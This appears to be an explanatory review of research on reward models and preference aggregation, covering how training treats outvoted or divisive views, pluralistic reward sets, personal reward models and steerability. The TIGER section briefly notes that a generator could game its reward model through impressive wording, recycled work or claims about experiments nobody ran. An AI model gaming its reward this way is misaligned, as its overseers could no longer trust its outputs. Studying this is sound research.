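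Qiu and colleagues then had 18 models answer 279 open-ended questions at least 30 times each. For every measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between one model's answers to the same question, D_inter is the distance between different models' answers to the same question, and D_random is the distance between randomly chosen answers. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no closer than randomly chosen answers.

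| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

By these figures, models express similar content in different wording, and each tends to end answers in its own way. But the 0.905 has part of the same problem as the original study, because random pairs mostly answer different questions. If different ideas about the same question had a distance of, say, 0.3, replacing D_random with that figure would lower N to 0.62.

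In five families of open models, different models' answers also became more similar in meaning but less similar in form from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by almost as much. Models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures on which the distance between them clearly changed. Individual models grew more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that clearly changed within a model.

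Preference training may cause some of the convergence in meaning. Qiu and colleagues followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after training on preferences. Their wording also grew more alike, though some differences in layout grew. This is only one pair of models, and both come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar training data could explain part of the result.

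### Twenty-five opinions of each answer

Comparing models' outputs doesn't show how a reward model would score an unusual answer. To test this, Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings on 50 of their questions. They sorted the models' answers to each question into 15 groups by similarity and took one answer from each group to give raters a varied set. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5. For each of 500 pairs of answers, 25 people also judged whether one answer was slightly better, much better or similar to the other. In total, 2,296 people gave 31,250 judgements. Many preference datasets have about three raters per answer, too few to tell a real division of opinion from one person's unusual rating.

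Jiang and colleagues then used six reward models and two AI judges to score the same answers. The judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, and each used one rubric for overall quality and another for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The researchers also used 56 ordinary language models to measure how predictable each answer was. They compared these scores with the average human rating using rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

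Even over all 750 answers, agreement was modest, with correlations averaging 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the AI judges. Predictability, as measured by language models, did slightly better, at 0.36, although nobody had trained those models to grade answers. We would expect this if raters favour familiar text, but predictable answers may also be clearer, and answers to different questions differ in many other ways.

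The paper's analysis makes two separate selections of answers, although its summary seems to describe a single set that divides raters "despite maintaining comparable overall quality". One selection keeps answers with similar average ratings, whether or not the raters disagreed about them. The other ranks answers by disagreement, whatever their average. The paper measures disagreement by the entropy of the 25 ratings, which is zero if they are all the same and highest if they are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

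| Answers compared | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 40% most similar in average rating, chosen across all questions | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| The 40% most similar, chosen within each question | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| The 120 with most disagreement | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| The 60 with most disagreement | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| The 30 with most disagreement | −0.073 | 0.070 |

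Agreement with the raters falls similarly in the pairwise comparisons. For the reward model that agreed best on pairs, a version of Tülu 3, it fell from 0.40 on all pairs to 0.17 on the 65% with the most disagreement. For GPT-4o, judging overall quality, it fell from 0.24 to 0.03.

### Why the correlations fall

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and AI judges are poorly calibrated on answers of similar quality and on answers people disagree about. Some of the drops are large, but some would happen with any imperfect judge.

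Choosing answers with nearly the same average rating lowers a correlation by itself. Suppose a reward model's score equals the human average plus a random error, and the correlation over all answers is 0.33. If the spread of the human averages halves and the error stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.17, even though the reward model is no worse. The human averages are also uncertain. If individual ratings typically differ from the mean by a point, the average of 25 ratings is uncertain by about 0.2 points, which may be enough to reorder answers of similar quality. The table fits this explanation. The reward models' correlation hardly fell when the similar answers were chosen within each question, which still let ratings vary from one question to another.

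A low correlation is not a fault when answers are equally good, because the ideal judge would give them all the same score, leaving no order to correlate with anything. Jiang and colleagues have a reasonable worry that reward models give such answers widely different scores and so train a generator to favor one of them for no good reason. Testing that would mean measuring how far apart the scores are, rather than whether they follow tiny differences in the human average.

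This objection applies less to the results on disagreement, but those rest on only 30 answers, few enough that chance can easily move a correlation by 0.35 in either direction. They also depend on how disagreement is defined. When Jiang and colleagues instead ranked answers by the share of raters who did not choose the most common rating, the reward models' correlation on the 30 most disputed answers was 0.38, higher than on the full set. With another measure, which corrects for agreement by chance, the AI judges' correlation was 0.32, also slightly above their overall figure. These two results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its findings as consistent across methods.

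Entropy is also a poor way to identify the answers that matter most here, those that a minority loves and the rest reject. If half the raters score an answer 1 and half score it 5, its entropy is 1 bit. If a third score another answer 2, a third score it 3 and a third score it 4, its entropy is about 1.6 bits. The second answer therefore ranks as more disputed, though nobody gave it the lowest or highest score.

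For pairs, the paper uses a different formula:

disagreement = 1 − (larger vote + ½ × ties) / all votes

A pair gets 0.5 if the raters split evenly between the two answers, but also if all 25 call the answers similar. The most "disputed" pairs can therefore include some where the raters all agreed that neither answer was better.

### What the ratings could show about outvoted ideas

The ratings bear more directly than the other part of the study on whether training can reward an idea that most raters reject, because they are compared with the reward models' scores. But the comparison always uses the average rating, and a reward model can match the average perfectly without giving an answer any credit for being a minority's favourite. Suppose 25 people rate two answers. One gets a 3 from everybody, and the other gets twelve 5s, twelve 1s and a 3. Both average 3, so a reward model that scored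 them equally would count as perfectly calibrated, even though twelve people gave the second answer a 5.

A fall in correlation also doesn't show which way the errors go. Reward models might score divisive answers too low, too high, or almost at random, and all three could produce the same fall. A more direct test would compare the scores of divisive and non-divisive answers with the same average rating. If the divisive answers scored lower after controlling for differences such as length, that would suggest a penalty for them. The published correlations don't settle this, but the dataset could, because it includes all 25 ratings for each answer.

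Even that test would have limits. When a minority of raters likes a metaphor, that is mostly a matter of taste, and the ratings contain nothing that could later prove them right, the way a map could if they were asked for the capital of Pennsylvania. Language models also wrote every answer, so raters had no chance to reject ideas so unusual that none of the models wrote them.

The similarity of models' answers is even weaker evidence about the reward model. Suppose a base model compares time to a river nine times as often as to a thief, and the reward model scores the two images equally. Under the formula for the optimal generator, the river keeps its 90% share of the two at any β. Now suppose the reward model scores the thief higher, by a margin equivalent to two in three raters choosing it. At β = 1, the odds in favour of the river fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the river still has an 82% share.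 Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that this reward model penalises unusual metaphors, when it actually scores the rarer one higher.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the base model uses both images equally often and the reward model scores the river higher by that same two-to-one margin, a strong penalty of β = 10 holds the river's share to 52%. The answers would look almost balanced, even though the reward model scores the thief lower every time.

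## Reward models that keep disagreement or learn one person's taste

Suppose a hundred people compare two research ideas, one ordinary and one odd. Ninety of them value the ordinary idea at 1 and the odd one at 0. The other ten value the ordinary idea at 0 and the odd one at 20, on the same scale. The odd idea has the higher average value, 2.0 against 0.9, but it loses the vote 90 to 10. If the base model proposes both ideas equally often and the reward model matches this vote, a generator trained with β = 0.1 proposes the odd one about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

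The vote would look the same if the ten enthusiasts were only mildly keen.

| Value of the odd idea to each of the ten | Its average value | Average value of the ordinary idea | Votes for the odd idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 of 100 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 of 100 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 10 of 100 |

Which idea is better on average depends on a number that nobody recorded. Some researchers therefore build reward models that keep more of the raters' disagreement. Others train a reward model on one person's ratings, so that other raters can't outvote that person.

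### What pooled votes measure

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what an ordinary reward model learns when its input leaves out something that affects raters' choices, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. They call this missing information *hidden context*. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda ranking whatever the hidden context is, so the result covers one person judging by different standards on different days as well as people who disagree.

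They also give a formula that explains why strong feelings count for so little:

Borda(a) = E(F_z(u(a, z)))

Here u(a, z) is the value that rater z gives answer a, F_z(v) is the share of all answers that this rater values at v or less, and E is the average over raters. The formula replaces each rater's value for an answer with the answer's position in that rater's own ranking, so a rater's top answer counts the same whether the rater values it at 20 or at 2.

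A small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, with options numbered from 0 to 1, shows how much this can lower a divisive answer's score. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average value was still its number. Under the Borda formula, option 0.9 gets the same score as option 0.4, although its average value is more than twice as high. In the simulation, an ordinary reward model learned scores that closely followed the Borda scores.

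Ranking by votes normally gives the same order as ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The odd idea breaks the second condition because people disagree about it far more than about the ordinary one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whose users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to leave out information that poorer applicants badly need. Choosing by average value gives the better answer here, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". In the example of the two ideas, one rater who claimed to value the odd idea at 200 would raise its average as much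 as ten who valued it at 20.

Developers could ask raters to score ideas on a scale instead of voting yes or no. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, imagine an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each have 60% approval. The two look alike in a yes-or-no poll, but a graded scale could show that opinions on abortion cluster at the extremes. They asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then trained a model to predict a larger group's ratings from those of a few people. The model needed 54% fewer people than simple averaging to reach the same accuracy. When they reduced the ratings to yes or no, the model had almost no advantage over averaging.

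But rating scales have a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 5, the ten enthusiasts could give the odd idea at most 5, so its average would fall to 0.5 and the ordinary idea would again score higher.

### Predicting a spread of scores

The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. The range stands for how the answer's value varies with the hidden context. In one version it is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

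P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

To match the vote on the two ideas, this version must give the odd idea a lower mean than the ordinary one. P equals 10% only when the expression inside Φ is about −1.28, and that expression is negative only when the odd idea's mean is lower, whatever the spreads. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It can represent ninety low values and ten high ones, but comparisons still don't determine whether the high values should be 2 or 20.

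The method does detect that something is dividing the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They didn't tell the reward model which standard applied. When they trained the bell-curve version on the helpfulness data alone, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the predicted variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two together. The drop correctly indicated that a hidden factor mattered.

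They then used the predicted ranges to guard against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data rated the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. The second version of the new method did so in 13% of cases when it scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

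Scoring an answer by the bottom of its range penalises whatever some raters strongly dislike. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it would make things worse for the odd idea. If a reward model had the true values in the example, the ordinary idea would score 1 and the odd one 0 at the 20th percentile. At the 95th, the ordinary idea would still score 1, but the odd one would score 20. The developer has to choose the percentile and can't tell from the ratings which one is right. A high percentile would also promote every bad idea that ten people love.

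### Whether reward models notice a split

Developers could at least treat disputed answers differently if their reward models could recognise them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can, using two datasets that record several people's judgements of each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

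The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. Many pairs had more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what people want rather than careless rating, which undermines the usual practice of treating it as noise. But many of the minority's votes are for a shorter answer or a bulleted list, so even a reward model that preserved all of the minority's votes could learn little about unpopular ideas.

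In theory, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote should give two answers similar scores when raters are evenly split. But for a new pair, it must predict the split from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues tested how well different reward models did this on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They measured the chance that a reward model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

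| Reward model | Picks the preferred answer: MultiPref | Spots disputes: MultiPref | Picks the preferred answer: HelpSteer2 | Spots disputes: HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority verdicts | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Bell curve, original training | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Bell curve, revised training | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
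| Probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing at recognising disputes, even when trained on every vote. The definition of a dispute may explain part of this. A disputed pair had to include at least one strong preference, so its two answers may differ more than those in a pair on which everyone mildly agreed.

The bell-curve model with the original training, which is the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, detected some disputes but was much worse at picking the answer people preferred. The revised training, which also used ties and the strength of each preference, removed this loss of accuracy.

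The model in the last row predicts the probability that people will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of a 1 and a 5. An answer that half the raters rate 1 and half rate 5 gets 0.25, while one whose ratings are spread over 2, 3 and 4 gets zero. Entropy, the measure in the 25-rater study, can be higher for the second answer. But the model's score of 0.65 for spotting disputes is only good enough to suggest which answers people should look at again.

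AI judges had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner for 74% of the disputed pairs and 73% of the pairs with a clear favourite. Zhang and colleagues think it should call disputed pairs ties, and they recommend that tests of general ability leave out questions that divide people. Models would then lose no points for reasonable minority answers, but they would get no credit for good ones either. A tie is also the wrong verdict when the minority is right, for example when only a minority knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

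In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to improve an ordinary reward model without collecting more human votes. They had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, then trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when those votes agreed. Three people estimated how ten others would split on each of 150 test pairs. On questions with several good answers, the reward model's correlation with these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not settle how to represent minority views fairly. Ten votes from one language model may also differ for reasons that have little to do with how people differ.

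### Several reward functions for one population

A reward model that gives each answer a single score applies the same ranking to every rater. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose using several reward functions, each with its own ranking, and giving them weights that add up to one. For any two answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher should match the share of people who prefer A. In the example of the two ideas, a function with weight 0.9 could score the ordinary idea higher, and another with weight 0.1 could score the odd one higher.

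They call a set of functions *ε-pairwise calibrated* if

E((p̂ − p*)²) ≤ ε

Here p* is the share of people who prefer the first answer of a pair, p̂ is the combined weight of the functions that prefer it, and E is the average over questions and pairs of answers from the base model. The method requires data on how people split on each pair, but not on how each person voted or which group each person belongs to.

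Their main theorem is that about 1/(4ε) functions are enough, regardless of population size. In the proof, k people are drawn at random and each person's reward function gets a weight of 1/k. For any pair, the expected share of them who prefer A is p*, and the variance of that share is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all possible draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw must have an error that small. For ε = 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, 25 functions are enough.

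The theorem guarantees that such a set exists, but Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. This holds even for a single question when the exact vote on every pair is known.

The larger problem for outvoted ideas is that the error measure only slightly penalises leaving out a minority. If every vote splits 90 to 10, one function that always sides with the 90 has a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. It meets the same standard as the 25 functions while ignoring the 10. A developer who cares about small minorities would need a much smaller ε, or a separate check on the votes those minorities lose.

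Halpern and colleagues also worry about the opposite danger, a function that approves of things most people would strongly reject. They give each function a *disagreement score*, the chance that it disagrees with a random person about a random pair. They prove that developers can remove functions with very high scores without losing much calibration. If every vote splits 90 to 10, the majority's function has a score of 0.1 and the minority's 0.9. A rule that removes functions scoring more than twice the lowest possible score would then remove the minority's. A function that disagrees with the majority only on a few odd ideas would survive, because the score averages over all pairs.

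To build a set, Halpern and colleagues trained one reward model on the vote shares, then trained each new model to correct the remaining errors, adjusting all the weights after each addition. They built sets of up to eight reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM came from models' scores instead of people. On all four datasets, two to four reward models predicted the votes on new questions better than any single ranking could, even one that always matched the majority. Adding more than about six brought little improvement. The models in each set also ranked answers differently, with rank correlations between them ranging from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref.

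The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it treats a single reward model as if it predicted a unanimous vote every time. A Bradley–Terry model can express a 60–40 split through the gap between its scores. Halpern and colleagues answer that when a generator is trained with a very small β, its output depends on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps. This defence is reasonable for small β but weaker for a larger β, where the gaps affect how often the generator gives each answer.

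They suggest that a developer with a calibrated set of reward functions could train one generator for each, then show users all the answers, let users choose a generator, or pick one at random according to the weights. Random picking would produce the unusual idea about one time in ten. It suits differences of taste, such as the choice of a vegan dish, but not questions of fact. A related approach is to train one generator to give a target mix of viewpoints.

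The functions also might not match anyone's real opinions. Suppose half of a population ranks three ideas A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is then a tie. Every vote would also be a tie if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The two populations produce identical data, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. Halpern and colleagues recognise this limit and say that finding people's favourites would require richer questions, such as asking them to rank several answers or choose the best one.

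### A reward model for one researcher

Training a reward model on one person's ratings removes the need to combine votes. If that person were one of the ten enthusiasts, the odd idea would get the higher score. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with research ideas in *TIGER*. They collected 400 requests that people had sent to Hypogenic AI, a service for generating research ideas, and had five language models write 2,000 ideas, five per request.

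Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. Three AI models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated them, giving seven scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. Each reward model learned to predict its rater's scores and how that rater would rank the ideas for a given request. They used 320 requests for training and the other 80 to test whether each reward model could predict which of two ideas its rater had scored higher.

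| Reward model trained on ratings by | Correct on PhD researcher 1's ratings | Correct on PhD researcher 2's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Haiku | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's reward model predicted the other researcher's ratings almost as well as its own researcher's, so much of what the models learned was taste the two researchers shared. For PhD researcher 1, the personal model was only 1.9 percentage points better, and that may be an overestimate because the team tested the models on the same 80 requests it used to choose which version of each to keep. A sharper test of personal taste would count only pairs on which the two researchers disagreed.

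The models trained on AI ratings did worse, and the one trained on Haiku's ratings predicted PhD researcher 2's ratings less accurately than guessing would. The comparison is not quite even, because only the models trained on AI ratings received a summary of earlier research. The AI raters had similar tastes. The reward models trained on Gemini's and Haiku's ratings each predicted the other rater's preferences correctly about 91% of the time, so adding one of these raters to a panel that already included the other would contribute little independent opinion.

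### Keeping the generator honest

Gu and colleagues next used each reward model to train a small generator, Qwen3-8B. The generator wrote eight ideas for each request, and training made it more likely to write ideas like those scoring above the group's average. Training used no KL penalty, so without other safeguards the generator could learn to score well through impressive wording, recycled work or claims about experiments that nobody had run.

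To prevent this, another model first rewrote each idea in plain language, and the reward model scored only the rewritten version. An AI judge also marked the original from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to earlier research, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each mark s became a penalty of (4 − s)/4. The full reward was

R = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

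Rewriting ideas in plain language can stop confident wording from raising their scores, but it does not make an unfamiliar idea familiar. The quality judge is a more serious problem for outvoted ideas, because its five penalties can total 5 points while the PhD researchers' ratings span only 4. An idea that a researcher loves can therefore lose to one the researcher merely likes if the judge penalizes the loved idea as unimportant or impractical. General opinion can re-enter the training this way, even though the training was meant to follow one person's taste.

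In tests with the generator trained for Terra, the quality judge also seemed to matter more than personal taste. Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version that lacked the quality judge, 51 with a version that lacked the taste score, and 45 with a version that lacked rewriting. The quality judge was clearly needed to stop the generator from exploiting the taste score, and some of the improvement users see may be better quality by ordinary standards.

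### When that researcher is the judge

In the final test, each rater compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, without knowing which was which. PhD researcher 1 chose the personal generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD researcher 2 did so in 17 of 30. If they had no real preference, results at least this favourable would occur by chance about 10% of the time for researcher 1 and 30% for researcher 2. The AI raters judged 76 pairs each and chose their own generator's idea in 57% to 68% of them. These results are encouraging for such a small generator, but the evidence from people is limited.

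A generator could beat GPT-4.1 by writing better ideas in general, without learning one person's taste. Gu and colleagues therefore had each AI rater compare ideas from its own generator with ideas from the generators trained for the other two raters. Each rater preferred its own generator's ideas, and the other generators won between 3% and 37% of the pairs. This is better evidence of personal taste, but it comes only from AI raters. The corresponding test for people would have PhD researcher 1 compare ideas from their own generator with ideas from PhD researcher 2's.

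In one published example, the generator had to propose ideas for creating environments in which language models practice using tools. Before training, it proposed a broad system with several interacting agents. After training on Haiku's taste, it proposed a controlled comparison of two ways to track changes in the environment. The new idea is narrower and easier to test, but it isn't clear that most researchers would reject it.

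TIGER shows that developers can train a generator on one rater's preferences without averaging them with anyone else's. Such a generator could favour an idea that everyone else dislikes, whether its rater had unusual insight or just an obsession. Consistent ratings don't show which, since a person can be consistently wrong. One check would be to compare a researcher's past ratings with what later happened to the ideas. The 2,000 ideas in this dataset have no such history, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the scientific impact of generated ideas would require carrying out the proposed studies.

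## Whether a trained model can still produce the outvoted view

Few people will ever have a model trained on their own ratings. Most share one with millions of others, so someone who wants an unpopular view has to ask the model for it. Whether that works depends on the model's steerability, which feedback training might damage even when developers only mean to change the default answer. Dierking and colleagues tested this by training models towards one side of a disagreement and then asking them for the other side.

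### Training towards one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each offers two reasonable actions from opposite ends of one of Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One is a choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. Others contrast personal choice with loyalty to a group, or deference to a leader with an equal say for everyone.

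The team trained each model twelve times, once towards each end of each dimension. Averaged over the twelve runs, a model's original leanings cancel out, so before training it takes the side it will be trained towards half the time. The team trained on 1,417 of the questions and tested on the other 1,536. They kept every question about work or family for testing, to check whether the effect spread to new topics.

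GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all learned from example answers. Llama also went through RLHF with a reward model, and GPT-4.1 mini through direct preference optimisation. The team then asked each test question without mentioning either side, and again with instructions to answer from each side in turn. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

After training on example answers, Llama took the trained side by default on 100% of test questions. Its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and had already dropped to 27% after the first 48 of more than 1,300 updates. Results on questions about work and family were almost the same as on the familiar topics.

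The loss was less complete when the team had the models answer in their own words instead of choosing from multiple-choice options. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. When asked for the side opposed to its training, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards. So a model that almost never picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in prose, though less firmly.

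A developer can also train a model to take one side by default without losing the ability to steer it to the other, at least under a strong KL penalty. After direct preference optimisation, GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side almost every time at every strength of the penalty. But its steerability stayed above 80% under a strong penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% under a weak one (β = 0.05). Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the KL weight, so they list these settings as 0.5 and 20.

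### When some of the labels disagree

In the RLHF runs, the team also flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions to imitate a divided population. The table shows how often the trained model sided with the majority by default, with β converted to the KL weight.

| β | No labels flipped | 25% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 93% | 70% |

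When the penalty was weak, it made no visible difference if a quarter of the labels favored the minority's side. The reward models trained on those labels still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every test question, though by smaller margins than with unanimous labels. At β = 0.001, the amplification described earlier makes even a small margin enough to produce the same result.

With 45% flipped, the typical margin was only about 0.01, and the reward models scored the majority's side higher on roughly two-thirds of the test questions. That is close to the 70% in the table, as expected if the generator's output depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

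Random flipping made the minority view hard for the reward model to learn, because nothing in a question's text indicated whether its label had been flipped. The majority's rule was therefore the easiest to learn. Real dissenters often agree with each other about something, for instance that plans should be flexible for holidays but not for surgery, and a reward model might learn a pattern like that.

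The RLHF percentages show which of the two answer letters was likelier, not necessarily what the model would have written, because the trained models put less than half of their probability on those letters on average. In free text, the weaker penalty reduced steerability less, with Llama ending at 4.31 with β at 0.1 and at 5.38 with β at 0.001. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster under weaker penalties. The claim that more training pressure means less steerability therefore holds for choosing between options, but the free-text results don't support it for β.

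### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that ignores an instruction may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify that answer and still give the other one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate the two, they described one side of a dimension, showed the model the two actions, and asked which action expressed that side. The prompt stressed that the question was not about the model's own preference. They counted a question as recognised only if the model matched both sides correctly.

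Llama's recognition score fell from 76% to 11% during training on example answers, and its steerability fell at nearly the same pace. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, which suggests that the model can't produce the outvoted view.

The team then trained the twelve Llama models further on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, although this extra training did not require the models to adopt a view. The default stayed on the originally trained side for 90% of questions. That share fell sharply in only one of the twelve runs, to 35%. In free text, the models followed instructions slightly better than the original Llama had.

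This repair took little further training, which suggests that the first round had not erased much. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the gain may come from transfer between two closely related tasks. They don't claim that losing recognition makes a model less steerable.

Llama's score on the recognition test is another reason to doubt a literal "can't". It passed on 11% of questions, while guessing would pass on about a quarter. It chose the trained side even when asked which action matched the opposite principle. It may have learned to pick that kind of option whenever it saw two options, whatever the prompt asked. That would explain why it could still argue the other side in prose, where it had no options to pick from.

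A smaller experiment with Pew survey questions also fits poorly with the idea that a trained model can't produce the outvoted view. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. One-sided training lowered Llama's steerability from 46% to 31% but raised its recognition score from 13% to 33%.

The repair is limited for outvoted ideas because it requires the view to be known already. To write recognition questions, a developer needs a description of the neglected view and examples of answers that express it, and a user has to know that the view exists to ask for it. A research idea that nobody has proposed yet meets neither condition.

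### Setting the mix of views in advance

Steerability helps people who ask. Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in the default answers, which they call *stance-distribution matching*. The developer chooses a target mix q, such as 60% for one view and 40% for another, and training looks for the generator that maximises

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. In the third, p is the mix of views in the generator's own answers, and λ sets the charge for departing from the target. (They write the weight as 1/η.)

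The best generator under this objective gives each view s a share proportional to

p_R(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = λ/(λ + β)

where p_R(s) is the share that the view would get from ordinary training. Take the earlier case in which 60% of raters prefer A, the base model gives A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. Ordinary training leaves B with 1.7% of answers. With a 60–40 target, B gets 9.7% if λ is 0.1 and 32% if λ is 1. If λ stays at 1 while β shrinks towards zero, B still keeps about 31%, whereas ordinary training would wipe it out.

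Within each view, answers keep the same proportions relative to one another as under ordinary training. High-scoring arguments for B still displace low-scoring ones, but they no longer compete with arguments for A. This is attractive for a minority view, but the same reward model scores B's arguments, so if most of its raters disliked B, training may favor the version of B they found least objectionable.

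The training itself works with samples and AI judges:

1. A judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads each question and rates from 0 to 3 how far people at the two ends of the chosen dimension would answer it differently. The target applies only to questions rated 2 or 3.
2. The generator writes eight answers to each of eight questions.
3. For the relevant questions, the judge places each answer on a seven-point scale between the two views, or marks it as unusable.
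4. The program keeps a running tally of roughly the last 256 labels. Each usable answer earns an extra reward of log q(s) − log p̂(s), where p̂(s) is the recent share of its position. If a position should make up 25% of answers and has lately made up 5%, the extra reward is log 5, or about 1.6. If it has made up 50%, the extra reward is −0.7.
5. The program adds this to the reward model's score and updates the generator.

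Dierking and colleagues tried this twice on a small Llama model, rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target mix on another. In the run that rewarded competitive achievement, the default probability of that side rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence between the model's answers on authority and the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The other run ended further from its target, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the two rewards conflicted. The same AI judge labelled the answers in training and testing, so the results show closeness to the target only according to that judge's labels.

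The tally pools all relevant questions, so a generator could meet a 50–50 target on authority by telling everyone to defer to their boss and everyone to argue with their parents. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that users need to see the views in the right proportions overall, and that the model doesn't need to change its answer each time they repeat a question. That seems fair for questions of taste, but someone who wants the minority's view about bosses would still have to ask for it.

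### Who chooses the mix

The developer chooses the target here, and it can be anything, whereas preference matching and calibrated sets of reward functions take their proportions from raters' votes. Dierking and colleagues treat how to choose the target as a separate problem about values and leave it to later work.

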